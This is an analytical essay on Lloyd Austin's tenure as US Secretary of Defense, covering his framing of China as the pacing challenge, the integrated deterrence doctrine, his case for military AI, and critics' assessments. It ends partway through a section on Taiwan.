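# Lloyd Austin on integrated deterrence, China and military AI

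## How Austin described the competition with China

Lloyd J. Austin III, the first African American to lead the Pentagon, served as US Secretary of Defense under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. He had retired from the Army in 2016 after 41 years, the last three as head of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. As secretary, he made "integrated deterrence" the center of American defense strategy, meaning roughly that the armed services, the rest of the government and allies would coordinate to discourage attack. He also held that artificial intelligence would help prevent war if the military adopted it quickly and responsibly. He based both positions on his view of China.

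### Deterrence and the pacing challenge

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that attacking would be worse for it than holding back. The adversary decides whether to attack, which is why Austin talked so much about how things would look from Beijing. Before taking office, he told senators he wanted China to "think twice before it decides to take on the United States".

Austin called China the "pacing challenge", meaning the competitor against which the US military measures its plans, budgets and weapons. The term sets a planning standard and implies nothing about whether war is coming. The 2022 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main guidance document under Austin, called Russia the "acute threat", meaning that it was an immediate danger but not the standard for long-term planning. The Pentagon kept China as that standard even during the war in Ukraine, the largest in Europe since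 1945.

At his confirmation hearing on January 19, 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Austin said that Russia could still do a great deal of damage but was "in decline", while China was "ascending". The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Confirmation Hearing on the Expected Nomination of Lloyd J. Austin III* (2021), also shows that he described China in stronger terms under questioning. In his opening statement he called it "a pacing challenge". Senator Josh Hawley, who worried that some readers of the previous strategy had put China and Russia on the same level, asked whether there were others, and Austin answered that China was "the pacing threat". Hawley then asked whether the Pentagon should give priority to defeating a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan. Austin declined to discuss hypotheticals and repeated the American commitment to help Taiwan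 defend itself.

When Senator Angus King asked whether Beijing sought regional dominance, world dominance or economic power, Austin said "all of that". He considered China already a regional hegemon and believed it meant to become a dominant world power, but he thought cooperation was possible where interests overlapped. He told another senator that the United States still had a military edge but that the gap had "closed significantly".

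The label's practical effect is clearest in the budget. On June 10, 2021, Austin returned to the same committee to defend a $715 billion request. In his *Prepared Remarks Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2021), he cited two Chinese target dates, 2035 for completing military modernization and 2049 for a "world-class military", and argued that the United States had to outpace China's advances to remain a credible deterrent. A task force had reviewed the Pentagon's China policies, and the day before the hearing he had issued internal guidance on China as the "number one pacing challenge". The budget put money into hypersonic weapons, long-range missiles, microelectronics and AI, partly paid for by cutting older systems. He said the withdrawal from Afghanistan would free resources for the same purpose.

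Planning against one rival meant trade-offs in that 2021 request, in which the Army cut funds for missiles, munitions and conventional ammunition to protect its next-generation programs. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and by the end of his term Austin counted more than $5 billion spent since 2022 on raising production of munitions, including ordinary artillery shells. The war did not change the focus of his budget testimony, and in March 2023 he told the committee that competition with China drove the following year's request too.

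### Alarm and restraint in the first year

Austin gave his first big speech on the region, the Fullerton Lecture, in Singapore on July 27, 2021, for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London-based think tank. His tour was the first visit to Southeast Asia by a member of Biden's cabinet. Fulcrum's *US Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin's Southeast Asia Tour* describes worries there that Washington had neglected the region for six months.

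Austin criticized Beijing in a speech reported by Jim Garamone of the Pentagon's news service in *Austin Discusses Need for Indo-Pacific Partnerships in the Future*. He said that China's claim to most of the South China Sea had "no basis in international law", and he brought up China's pressure on India and Taiwan and its treatment of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. He also promised to pursue a "constructive, stable relationship" with China, including better crisis communications with its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He told Southeast Asian governments, many of which depend heavily on Chinese trade, that the United States was not asking them to choose between it and China.

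Austin repeated both parts of this message, with more alarm, on December 4, 2021, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, an annual gathering of members of Congress, commanders and defense executives. He said the PLA had undergone two decades of "breakneck modernization" and was on pace to become a peer competitor in Asia and eventually worldwide. He expected China to have at least 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. He cited Xi Jinping's own words as evidence of China's intent, including his assurance to party members that time and momentum were on China's side.

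In his Reagan Forum speech, Austin also said that China was "not 10-feet tall". Garamone reported in *Austin Tells Reagan Forum How U.S. Will Take on Challenge of China* that he ruled out a new Cold War, an Asian NATO and an anti-China coalition, and repeated that nobody had to choose sides. This restraint also had a use at home, beyond politeness toward Asian hosts. Deterrence depends on allies and adversaries believing that the United States would prevail, and a secretary who made China sound unstoppable would undermine that belief.

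The December speech is also hard to reconcile with Austin's January testimony. In January he described China as already a regional hegemon, but in December he said its military was still on its way to matching the American one in Asia. The December wording was more careful because it separated China's present strength from its future trajectory.

### Singapore, and the Chinese replies

From 2022, Austin described the competition mainly at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' annual meeting of defense ministers in Singapore. Chinese officers sit in the audience, and the Chinese minister usually speaks a day after the American. In his speech on June 11, 2022, Austin spoke mostly about partnership and Ukraine. The Institute for China-America Studies in Washington observed that he mentioned China directly almost only in the latter part.

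Austin said Chinese military aircraft were flying near Taiwan in record numbers, almost daily. He said that American policy on the island had not changed but Beijing's had. He added that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence and opposed unilateral changes by either side, and he again said it was not seeking a Cold War or an Asian NATO.

One of the most direct public challenges to Austin on American deterrence came from Jeffrey Ordaniel, an assistant professor at Tokyo International University. Ordaniel said Washington had promised consequences if China built artificial islands in the South China Sea, and again if it put forces on them. China had done both, so he asked what would be different now. Austin replied that there had been consequences, namely a more united region, according to Breaking Defense's *Austin* (2022). That is a real effect, but the warnings were meant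 to prevent both actions, and the islands are still there.

China's defense minister, General Wei Fenghe, answered from the same stage the next day. He rejected what he called American smears and threats. He described the Indo-Pacific strategy as an attempt to form an exclusive club, in the name of a free and open region, to contain one particular country. He said that if anyone dared to split Taiwan from China, the PLA would fight "to the very end", whatever the consequences. He also said it was up to Washington to repair the relationship.

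Austin and his Chinese counterpart met in Singapore in 2022. China then suspended several military channels in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the two men met again in Cambodia that November. By the 2023 Dialogue, China's defense minister was General Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018 over purchases of Russian arms. China refused a meeting, though Li shook Austin's hand at dinner. In his June 3 speech, *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific* (2023), Austin complained that a handshake was "no substitute for a substantive engagement". When asked about arms control, he said that the Chinese would first have to answer the phone.

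At the same session, Austin said that conflict over Taiwan was neither imminent nor inevitable. François Heisbourg, a French analyst, pointed out that serving American officers kept naming 2025 or 2027 as the year of danger. Austin replied that Xi had told his military to be capable of an operation by 2027, which "doesn't mean that he's made a decision to do that". Much of Austin's case rests on this distinction between capability and intention. Others can count China's ships, missiles and warheads, but the evidence that it intends to use them is weaker.

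In his speech on June 4, Li challenged Austin's premises. He said that a Cold War mentality was coming back, and that efforts to build NATO-like alliances in the Asia-Pacific amounted to "kidnapping" the countries of the region and would drag them into conflict. He also said that a severe clash between China and the United States would be an unbearable disaster for the world, and that the two could find ways to get along. Austin wanted to manage dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, but Li's remedy was for other countries to keep their warships and aircraft away from waters and skies near China and mind their own business.

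Austin wanted hotlines and rules of conduct so that American forces could keep operating near China without an accident. Li considered the operations themselves the provocation, and making them safer would not have changed that. Denials of an Asian NATO also carried little weight in Beijing compared with the measures Austin listed in his own speech: four new sites for American forces in the Philippines, a Marine regiment for Japan, nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and an exercise with the Philippines nearly twice the size of the previous year's. Austin presented these as responses to coercion, but a Chinese planner could see them as encirclement, much as Wei had seen the Indo-Pacific strategy the year before.

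Military talks revived after Biden met Xi in November 2023. Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, on May 31, 2024, and spoke at the next Dialogue the following day. He described a "new convergence" of countries around a shared view of security and repeated that war with China was neither imminent nor unavoidable. Dong refused another meeting that November over American arms sales to Taiwan. By the end of his term, Austin had the open line he had asked for since his first visit to Singapore, but Beijing could still close it in protest.

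### The version for home

Austin's best-known statement on China comes from *The Decisive Decade*, his speech at the Reagan Forum on December 3, 2022. He said China is the only country with "both the will and, increasingly, the power" to remake Asia and the wider world order along authoritarian lines. An earlier version, which he gave Congress in June 2021, did not mention China's will. He cited White House guidance that called China the only competitor able to combine economic, diplomatic, military and technological power in a sustained challenge.

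Austin gave this speech the day after he attended the unveiling of the B-21 stealth bomber. PBS's *Defense Secretary Austin says U.S. faces pivotal years in countering China's rise* noted that the Pentagon had warned that same week of some 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. He discussed deterrence mostly in terms of spending and weapons: $56 billion for airpower, nine new warships, hypersonic missiles and $34 billion for nuclear forces. Members of Congress, which had yet to pass the year's budget, were in the audience. Austin also said he had urged Wei in Cambodia to keep lines of communication open.

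Six months later in Singapore, Austin talked about intercepts, fishing rights, shipping lanes and the rights of small states, concerns his listeners could share without taking sides between Washington and Beijing. He did not use the line about reshaping the international order or the phrase "pacing challenge". To American audiences, he had described China as a rival for world leadership. I would not call this duplicity, since the intercepts and the rivalry are both real, but someone who read only one set of speeches would get a lopsided idea of his position.

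Austin continued to treat China as the benchmark for US defense even when two wars came first in his speeches. At the Reagan National Defense Forum on December 2, 2023, eight weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel, he opened with Israel and Ukraine and turned to China later. C. Todd Lopez of the Pentagon's news service reports in *Austin* that he still singled out China as the only rival that wanted to remake the international order and might become able to do so. Austin repeated that description almost word for word a year later in his farewell *Keynote Address* (2024) to the forum, shortly before leaving on his thirteenth trip to the Indo-Pacific as secretary.

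### How little of it concerned AI

Austin discussed technology throughout these speeches but mentioned AI only occasionally. At his confirmation hearing, he named it several times, along with quantum computing and space-based systems, among the things the military needed to keep its edge over China. At the 2021 Reagan Forum, he spoke of "responsibly leading the AI revolution". In the 2022 Reagan speech, he mentioned AI once, as something to develop with Australia and Britain. In the 2024 speech, he listed it with cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

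Austin said less about AI in Singapore. Garamone's report of the 2022 speech, *Austin Emphasizes Partnership as Path for Peace in Indo-Pacific*, lists stealth aircraft, unmanned platforms, anti-missile lasers and integrated sensors, but does not mention AI. Neither does the prepared text of the 2023 speech. AI came up that year only because John Chipman, the head of the IISS, asked how AI and other new technologies would affect deterrence in the region. Austin said that they would help keep a competitive edge, then talked about matching budgets to strategy, working with industry and his appointment of a chief digital and AI officer. He did not explain how any of this would change Beijing's decisions.

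## How integrated deterrence was meant to work, and what AI would add

Austin introduced integrated deterrence in a speech in Hawaii on April 30, 2021, as Admiral John Aquilino took over US Indo-Pacific Command from Admiral Philip Davidson. The head of that command would direct American forces in a war with China. VOA's *Next Major War Will Be 'Very Different,' US Defense Secretary Says* called the speech Austin's first significant one on policy. Austin said that he had spent most of two decades executing "the last of the old wars" and that the next major war would look very different.

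### The argument in Hawaii

In his prepared text, the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Remarks for the U.S. INDOPACOM Change of Command*, Austin said that deterrence had always meant convincing potential foes that the costs and risks of aggression far outweigh any benefit. But technology had changed where those foes could attack. American forces now had to defend space and cyberspace as well as land, sea and air, and they needed all five at once. For example, a fleet that loses its satellite links is in trouble even if nobody has fired at its ships.

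If each service plans only for its own domain, an enemy can look for the weakest one and attack there. Austin wanted enemies to know that the United States could respond "not just in that arena but in many others". As examples, he said that the Global Positioning System should keep working even if an enemy attacks it with missiles, cyber tools or space weapons, and that the United States might respond to an incident at sea with a cyber operation hundreds of miles away.

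Much of the speech was about bureaucracy. Responses like these require the services to routinely share information and weapons, and Austin admitted that as a commander he had sometimes guarded his own organization's share. He also wanted the military to work more closely with allies and with diplomats, giving the diplomats leverage and using force only as a last resort.

Austin did not mention China, but Davidson used his farewell remarks to accuse Beijing of trying to remake the international order, according to the Daily Times' *Pentagon chief calls for new vision for American defense*. Davidson had already warned that China might be able to take Taiwan by force within several years. In Singapore that July, Austin added that the mix of capabilities should be "tailored to a region's security landscape", Inside Defense reported.

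### Three ways to deter, applied to Taiwan

The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) formally defined integrated deterrence eighteen months after Austin's speech in Hawaii. It means working across military domains, regions and levels of conflict, and with allies and the rest of the US government, to reduce "competitors' perceptions of the net benefits of aggression relative to restraint". The Pentagon also listed faults in its earlier approach: competing priorities, vagueness about which actions it wanted to deter, attempts to deter behavior for which military tools are poorly suited, and poor internal coordination.

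The Pentagon set out three ways to deter, which it called denial, resilience and cost imposition. It did not publicly discuss a war over Taiwan in detail, but its general language is easy to apply to one.

**Denial** means making the attack fail. To invade Taiwan, China would have to move an army across roughly 100 miles of water. The United States would use submarines and long-range missiles, and Taiwan its mines and mobile anti-ship missiles, to try to sink the transports before they unloaded. The Pentagon gave denial special importance against enemies who could seize territory quickly, with this kind of case in mind.

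**Resilience** means surviving an attack and recovering from it. China might open a war by disabling American satellites and striking the bases on Guam. If American forces could switch to other satellites and keep flying from other airfields, China would gain less from striking first and have less reason to do it.

**Cost imposition** means punishing the attacker, whether or not the attack succeeds. The United States, Japan and European governments could cut off Chinese banks and block sales of advanced technology. The Pentagon also lists long-range strikes, offensive cyber operations and, as the final backstop, nuclear weapons.

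The Pentagon did not always give denial, resilience and cost imposition equal weight. In its short passage on deterring Chinese attacks, it promised better denial and more resilient American systems but left out cost imposition, which it included in the passages on North Korea and on countries bordering Russia. One likely reason is that China can retaliate with nuclear weapons and through trade. The plan for China depended mainly on persuading Beijing that an invasion would fail.

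### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Austin's own, makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose an adversary attacks if

p × B − C > R

where p is the chance of success as the adversary sees it, B is the value of the prize, C is the cost of fighting and R is the value of restraint, meaning what the adversary expects to have if it does not attack. Let p be 0.6, B 100, C 40 and R 10. Attack is then worth 60 − 40 = 20, which is more than 10, so the adversary attacks. If denial cuts p to 0.45, attack is worth only 5 and the adversary holds back. With these numbers the balance tips at p = 0.5.

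Changes to the other quantities matter too:

| What the adversary believes | p | C | R | Value of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 40 | 10 | 20 | Attack |
| The invasion will probably fail | 0.45 | 40 | 10 | 5 | Restraint |
| Punishment will be heavier | 0.60 | 55 | 10 | 5 | Restraint |
| The invasion will probably fail, but waiting gains nothing | 0.45 | 40 | 0 | 5 | Attack |

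In the last row, the defense is as strong as in the second, but deterrence fails because the adversary has stopped valuing peace. Chinese leaders might reach that point if they decided that they were permanently losing the chance to gain Taiwan. Austin's repeated statement that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence therefore contributed to deterrence, since it gave Beijing a reason to think that it could tolerate waiting. The Department of Defense allowed for this by telling its planners to consider how competitors expect the status quo to develop if they do not use force.

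The same arithmetic gives the best argument for integration. Suppose an invasion succeeds only if China disrupts American satellites and networks, lands its troops, and keeps reinforcements away. If Beijing gives each an 84 percent chance, and the three are independent, the chance of all three is about 0.6. If the United States lowers each estimate to 77 percent, the combined chance drops to about 0.46, which is low enough to deter in this example. A military that coordinates modest gains across several domains can therefore change the decision without a decisive advantage in any of them.

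Every quantity in the formula is the adversary's own estimate. If American war games put the chance of a successful invasion at 0.45 but Chinese leaders believe it is 0.6, they attack, even if the American estimate is right. A weapon they don't know about may help defeat them, but it can't deter them from attacking. This is why the Pentagon included a passage on information in its account of deterrence, and why it worried there about unknowingly driving a competitor to aggression.

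The Missile Defense Review, which the Pentagon published in the same volume, comes closest to this way of thinking. It credits missile defenses with "decreasing the probability of attack success" and with putting doubt into the enemy's planning. Interceptors lower the actual chance of success by shooting down missiles, while doubt about how many they will shoot down can lower the enemy's estimate of that chance before any launch.

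### What AI would change

In Hawaii, Austin devoted one sentence to AI, saying that it would "help us make decisions with more speed and rigor". He spent longer on edge computing, which processes data where a sensor collects it instead of sending it to a distant center first. He made a fuller case for AI on July 13, 2021, in Washington, at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI. Stephen Losey of Military.com reported that Austin called AI central to integrated deterrence.

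Speed was again the reason for using AI, which Austin described as a "force multiplier" that would help the military decide "faster and more rigorously" and integrate its work across all domains, as Collins reported in *Lloyd Austin* (2021). He also made promises about ethics and safety. Austin noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. VOA's *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence* reported that he also noted Beijing was already discussing using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

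"Force multiplier" is military jargon for something that makes existing forces more effective. In an invented example, a commander has 100 anti-ship missiles, and half of them hit a useful target. Software that raises the share to 65 percent would have the same effect as buying 30 more missiles. The software adds nothing without missiles, so AI in this role depends on the rest of the arsenal, and Austin never suggested otherwise.

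Austin was most specific when he connected AI to the Joint Warfighting Concept, the Pentagon's plan for how the services would fight together, which he had approved that spring. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021) quotes him as saying AI could play a critical role in all four of the concept's areas.

**Joint fires** means coordinating strikes so that any service can hit a target that another has found. For example, an Army aircraft might spot a ship for a Navy submarine to fire at. AI can search images for likely targets and pass on their positions. In the Army exercise Project Convergence, experimental software found targets in satellite imagery and sent coordinates to artillery in under 20 seconds, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *JAIC Calls for Wider, Governable AI Application in DoD*. The exercise demonstrated speed, but the Army ran it at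 its own proving ground in Arizona, where nobody was attacking the network. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned against fixating on finding targets when AI could also help with work such as planning deployments.

**Command and control** is how commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and give orders. The Pentagon's version, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), was meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. It later became CJADC2, with a C for "Combined" added to include allies. AI could sort thousands of reports and suggest which unit is best placed to act. All of this requires connected systems, and the NSCAI, the commission that hosted Austin, wanted the Pentagon to define a common network for AI applications by the end of 2021.

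**Contested logistics** means moving fuel, ammunition and spare parts while an enemy tries to stop them. In the Pacific, the distances are enormous and ships would be obvious targets. Austin's closest example was Project Salus, which began in March 2020. C. Todd Lopez reported in *Ethics Key to DoD AI Development* (2021) that it used AI to predict shortages of water, medicine and other supplies during the pandemic. The forecasting problem is similar, but Project Salus did not have to deal with an enemy sinking supply ships or feeding the system false data.

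**Information advantage** means understanding the situation sooner and more accurately than the enemy, and stopping the enemy from interfering with that understanding. Defense Daily reported that General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered AI key to it. Austin pointed to Pathfinder, a system that combines data from military, commercial and government sensors in real time to detect airborne threats. A single radar might miss a low-flying missile or mistake it for something else, and comparing several sources makes both errors less likely.

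### From faster decisions to a lower p

Faster American decisions can deter China only through a series of steps that ends with China lowering its estimate of its chances of success.

First, AI has to shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it, without adding so many errors that the gain is lost. The time saved then has to matter militarily, as it plausibly would in a war over Taiwan. Transports are most vulnerable while they load, cross and unload, so if a strike arrives an hour late, the troops may already be ashore. If more strikes arrive in time, fewer soldiers land and the real chance of a successful invasion falls.

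*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, stresses the need for a faster tempo than the adversary's. If China's commanders speed up by the same amount, the United States avoids falling behind but does not necessarily gain an advantage.

Finally, Chinese leaders have to learn of the improvement and believe in it. They can count American submarines and photograph new airfields, but they cannot easily see that an American headquarters now makes a decision in two minutes that used to take twenty. Exercises can make some of this visible. News coverage of the July speech includes Austin's remarks on speed, rigor and integration, but nothing on how Beijing would find out about them. This gap is the weakest part of his public argument, because deterrence depends on what the adversary believes.

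At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor in Hawaii, said that cheap drones had made it harder to seize another country's territory, which "mostly favors the defense", according to the Reagan Foundation's transcript, *Deterrence by Design*. He called AI the larger trend surrounding this and other changes. According to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, AI is valuable because it can process battlefield data faster than a human adversary can. Paparo's argument is easier to connect to Taiwan than Austin's because it starts with a weapon that an invader can see and then explains what AI adds to it.

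### How much of the doctrine depends on AI

AI is less prominent in the 2022 strategy than in Austin's July 2021 speech. The term "artificial intelligence" appears four times in the strategy, and never in the chapter on integrated deterrence. That chapter does list "autonomous systems", along with long-range strike, undersea and hypersonic weapons, among the capabilities the Pentagon would develop for denial over the medium to long term. Autonomous systems can operate with little or no human direction, and many use AI, but the chapter does not discuss the AI itself.

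The document first mentions AI as a danger, in a passage on technologies that complicate escalation. The Department of Defense warned that new applications of AI, quantum science and other fields could change combat and disrupt American supply chains and logistics. Fifteen months earlier, Austin had named logistics as one area where AI would help. Both can be true, because a technology that helps one side keep its supplies moving can help the other side find and interrupt them.

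The next two mentions are in the chapter on building long-term advantages. The Pentagon promised to "fuel research and development" in directed energy, hypersonic weapons, integrated sensing and cyber. For "trusted artificial intelligence and autonomy", it would be a "fast-follower" where commercial markets were leading, meaning it would let others invent the technology and try to adopt it quickly. It also promised reforms to bring its data, software and AI efforts together and get them to the troops sooner. The last mention concerns recruiting people with AI skills.

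Being a fast follower was a sensible choice for a technology that companies were developing mostly for civilian customers. But it changes the case for AI as a deterrent. An advantage from a secret government laboratory may last until someone steals it, but rivals can often buy or imitate something similar to commercial technology, so the advantage has to come from adopting it sooner and using it better.

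A more generous reading is that the strategy's planners had AI in mind even though they left it off their list of weapons. The chapter on force planning covers information advantage, command and control, targeting and logistics, nearly the same areas Austin had listed in July 2021. In that chapter the Pentagon also explicitly linked speed to denial, saying it would improve "the speed and accuracy of detection and targeting" to strengthen its ability "to deny aggression". Anyone planning to do that in 2022 would have considered AI. The commission's final report supports this reading. In a passage quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlespace*, the commissioners predicted that AI-enabled warfare would "not hinge on a single new weapon" and would depend on applying the technology throughout the military. On that view, one would expect AI to be absent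 from a list of weapons.

The generous reading is only partly convincing, because the Pentagon named other supporting technologies when it thought they mattered to deterrence. In its passage on resilience, it listed modern encryption and a particular approach to network security. In the accompanying Nuclear Posture Review, it also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon wanted faster decisions in conventional war, but in nuclear matters it stressed giving the president enough time to deliberate.

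Austin's speech at the Reagan Forum in December 2022, five weeks after the strategy came out, had the same balance. He presented weapons and spending through the repeated phrase "Deterrence means", applying it in turn to airpower, seapower, long-range fires, space and cyberspace, and a nuclear arsenal. He did not include AI in that list and mentioned it only once, later in the speech, when discussing AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain.

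The audience explains part of the difference. In July 2021 Austin was speaking to people who had spent years studying AI, and in December 2022 he was trying to get a budget passed. The budgets also fit the second speech better. He told the AI commission that the Pentagon would spend about $1.5 billion on its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center over five years, or some $300 million a year, while he wanted $56 billion for airpower in a single year. The center's budget was only part of the Pentagon's AI spending, but the gap is still wide. Austin counted more than 600 AI efforts across the Pentagon, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he ranked AI among the top technology priorities in a $112 billion research request.

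AI was part of Austin's plan for fighting a war, and he gave credible reasons to think it could make American forces more effective. It was much less important to his theory of deterrence. Denial, resilience and cost imposition would all make sense without it, and when he had to tell Congress what would keep China from attacking, he talked about things Beijing could count.

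## Whether integrated deterrence and military AI make war less likely

### A new name for an old practice

Kelly Grieco, a defense analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, thought integrated deterrence was "old-fashioned deterrence" under a new label. In expert comments the Stimson Center published on the 2022 strategy, she argued that the United States had combined its military with diplomacy, alliances and economic pressure for decades. She also objected to the Pentagon taking on the job of coordinating government agencies, which belongs to the National Security Council at the White House, so Austin had built his strategy around something he did not control. She wanted the Pentagon to drop the term, adopt deterrence by denial, and design its forces to match.

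An unoriginal concept can still be useful if it helps officials choose between priorities. An instruction to integrate everything gives them little help in choosing between submarines for the Pacific and troops for Europe. When the strategy was launched, Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the public version set no goals for numbers of bombers, ships or divisions. In *Bring the National Defense Strategy into Balance*, Grieco (2024) wrote that the Pentagon had promised "ruthless prioritization" in favor of the Pacific but failed to deliver it, and that integrated deterrence was too broad to help. Officials also disagreed about the concept's scope, and some leaders understood it more broadly than the 2022 strategy did, according to NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher.

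The Pentagon could answer in part that its 2022 strategy ranked China in the Indo-Pacific ahead of Russia in Europe, but that ranking came from the idea of a pacing challenge, not from integrated deterrence. Colin Kahl, Austin's policy chief, added that the Pentagon had sent Congress the classified version early so that members could check the budget against it. Two of Grieco's colleagues, Christopher Preble and James Siebens, also saw some merit in the concept. One Stimson contributor pointed out that a threat of sanctions is weak if important allies or American companies will not go along, which is a good reason to coordinate beforehand, but conceded that the Pentagon has little to do with enforcing sanctions.

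The most damaging criticism of integrated deterrence concerns its execution. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), a bipartisan panel of eight set up by Congress, unanimously found no plan for implementing it and few signs that the government was consistently combining its tools. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), a separate commission on nuclear strategy had also found "little evidence" of implementation. But the defense commissioners wanted the same approach, which they called "all elements of national power", and they credited Washington with strengthening its alliances in Asia and Europe. Austin's idea had therefore shown results with allies but few in the rest of the government.

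### Sanctions in place of ships

Thomas Spoehr, a retired Army general at the conservative Heritage Foundation, worried that integrated deterrence would become an excuse to buy fewer weapons. He made this case in *Bad Idea*, a late 2021 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 even though it expected condemnation and sanctions. China dismissed a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea as waste paper. Spoehr thought Americans overrated such penalties because they cared about international reputation and assumed that others did too. He considered military strength more dependable because an enemy can compare forces and see that it would lose.

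One of Spoehr's historical examples counts against his argument, because it shows that military strength can also fail to deter. He credited the Royal Navy with keeping Germany in check in the early twentieth century, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914, when that navy was the largest in the world.

Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, was the leading critic in Congress. He asked at one hearing whether integrated deterrence was "a smokescreen for cutting our investments in hard power", according to a statement carried by WisPolitics. In an op-ed on his site, Mike for Wisconsin, he accused Austin of assuming that allies and "galloping advances in technology" could make up for a lack of strength. Some Democrats had related worries. Military Times' *After Ukraine invasion, is US deterrence strategy already outdated* (2022) reported that Elaine Luria of Virginia wanted a shift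 from punishment to denial, with enough forces overseas to make denial credible. She was speaking in May 2022, five months before the Pentagon published a strategy that relied mainly on denial against China.

In a conversation in the Brookings Institution's *The 2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), Kahl replied to the charge that integrated deterrence shifted the Pentagon's responsibility to others. He said it required the Pentagon to do more and others to do more alongside it. The administration had asked for $773 billion, he said, including $11 billion for cyber operations, almost $28 billion for space and $7 billion for long-range weapons. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, quoted Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, calling the military's ability to fight and win the "cornerstone" of integrated deterrence.

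Gallagher answered that inflation had turned the budget into a cut. He told Fox News that the Pentagon had assumed 2 percent inflation and that, at 7 percent, its $773 billion would be worth closer to $600 billion, according to WisPolitics. His complaint was fair, but he greatly overstated the loss. One year of inflation at 7 percent instead of the expected 2 percent would reduce the budget's buying power by about $36 billion. It would take almost four years of 7 percent inflation, with no increase in the budget, to reduce its value to $600 billion.

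The critics had better evidence that Austin bought too little than that he did so because he believed in integrated deterrence. None of this establishes the second claim. The CNAS researchers Stacie Pettyjohn and Hannah Dennis found that the request made some progress on advanced munitions and overseas bases but that the Pentagon needed to do more. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy went further, finding that American forces lacked the capabilities and the numbers to be confident of deterring a war or winning one. It judged that China had "largely negated" the American advantage in the western Pacific and that American industry could not produce the munitions that the United States and its allies needed.

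More ships would also not solve every problem. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who had used the phrase "integrated deterrence" in a 2019 book, gave an example in The Hill's *Integrated deterrence* (2022). If China occupied one of the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, without firing a shot, bombing the troops might be a worse response than reinforcing the region and punishing China economically. He thought the same tools might suit a partial blockade of Taiwan. O'Hanlon admitted that the concept was a slogan and far from a plan, but he did not think it had to replace military power.

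### What the invasion of Ukraine tested

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, ten months after Austin introduced integrated deterrence in Hawaii. Defense News' *Congressman argues US deterrence strategy failed to protect Ukraine* (2022) reports that Gallagher described the invasion at a hearing as the concept's first real-world test, "and it failed".

Some Pentagon officials claimed success. Sasha Baker, one of Kahl's deputies, told the House Armed Services Committee that the sanctions and the allied response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine were "integrated deterrence in action". Gallagher replied that her theory required a country to "get invaded and pillaged" before the West would act, according to WisPolitics. His logic was right, because deterrence was meant to prevent the invasion, even if punishing Russia might discourage the next attack.

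Austin was more careful when Gallagher questioned him at a House hearing on April 5. He first said his objectives were to defend the United States, unify and defend NATO, send aid to Ukraine and manage escalation. Pressed further, he agreed that it had also been "a goal to deter [Putin] from invading Ukraine". He denied that the campaign had failed, saying it was still in progress and Putin was facing consequences. He also cited General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had said that deterring Putin would have been very difficult without troops on the ground, which the administration had decided early on not to send.

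Russia did not invade a NATO country while Austin was in office, but this is weak evidence that integrated deterrence works. NATO's promise of mutual defense dates from 1949 and the doctrine only from 2021, and Russia may simply have had no plan to attack NATO members, or no troops to spare. Defenders of the doctrine can argue that the invasion of Ukraine does not count against it, because the 2022 strategy promised to deter Russian attacks on the United States, NATO and other allies, and Ukraine was not an ally. But the Pentagon published that text eight months after the invasion, and Austin had already told Congress that preventing the invasion was a goal.

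The invasion of Ukraine is a better test of cost imposition than of the whole doctrine, because Washington threatened sanctions and supplied some weapons but kept its own forces out. The formula from the previous section shows how large the threatened punishment then had to be. Austin told the House that the Russians had expected to capture Kyiv very quickly, so suppose that Moscow put p, its chance of success, at 0.9. With B at 100 and R at 10, the expected cost C would have to be above 80 to prevent an attack. If Moscow had put p at 0.45, a cost above 35 would have been enough.

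Ukraine was much harder to conquer than Putin expected. That saved Kyiv but did not prevent the war, because he found out only after he had invaded.

Austin resisted drawing lessons for Taiwan from the invasion of Ukraine, telling Gallagher that the two cases were "completely different scenarios" and declining to speculate about Xi Jinping's thinking. But when Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, later suggested that the sanctions on Russia must be giving Xi second thoughts, Austin agreed. These answers conflict, because if the cases are too different for the failure in Ukraine to count against American policy toward Taiwan, the encouraging lesson from the sanctions is weaker too.

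### Why peace over Taiwan proves little

China has not invaded Taiwan, but this is poor evidence that integrated deterrence kept the peace, because few people in Austin's Pentagon expected an invasion during his term. Kahl said in November 2022 that he did not think one was likely in the next couple of years.

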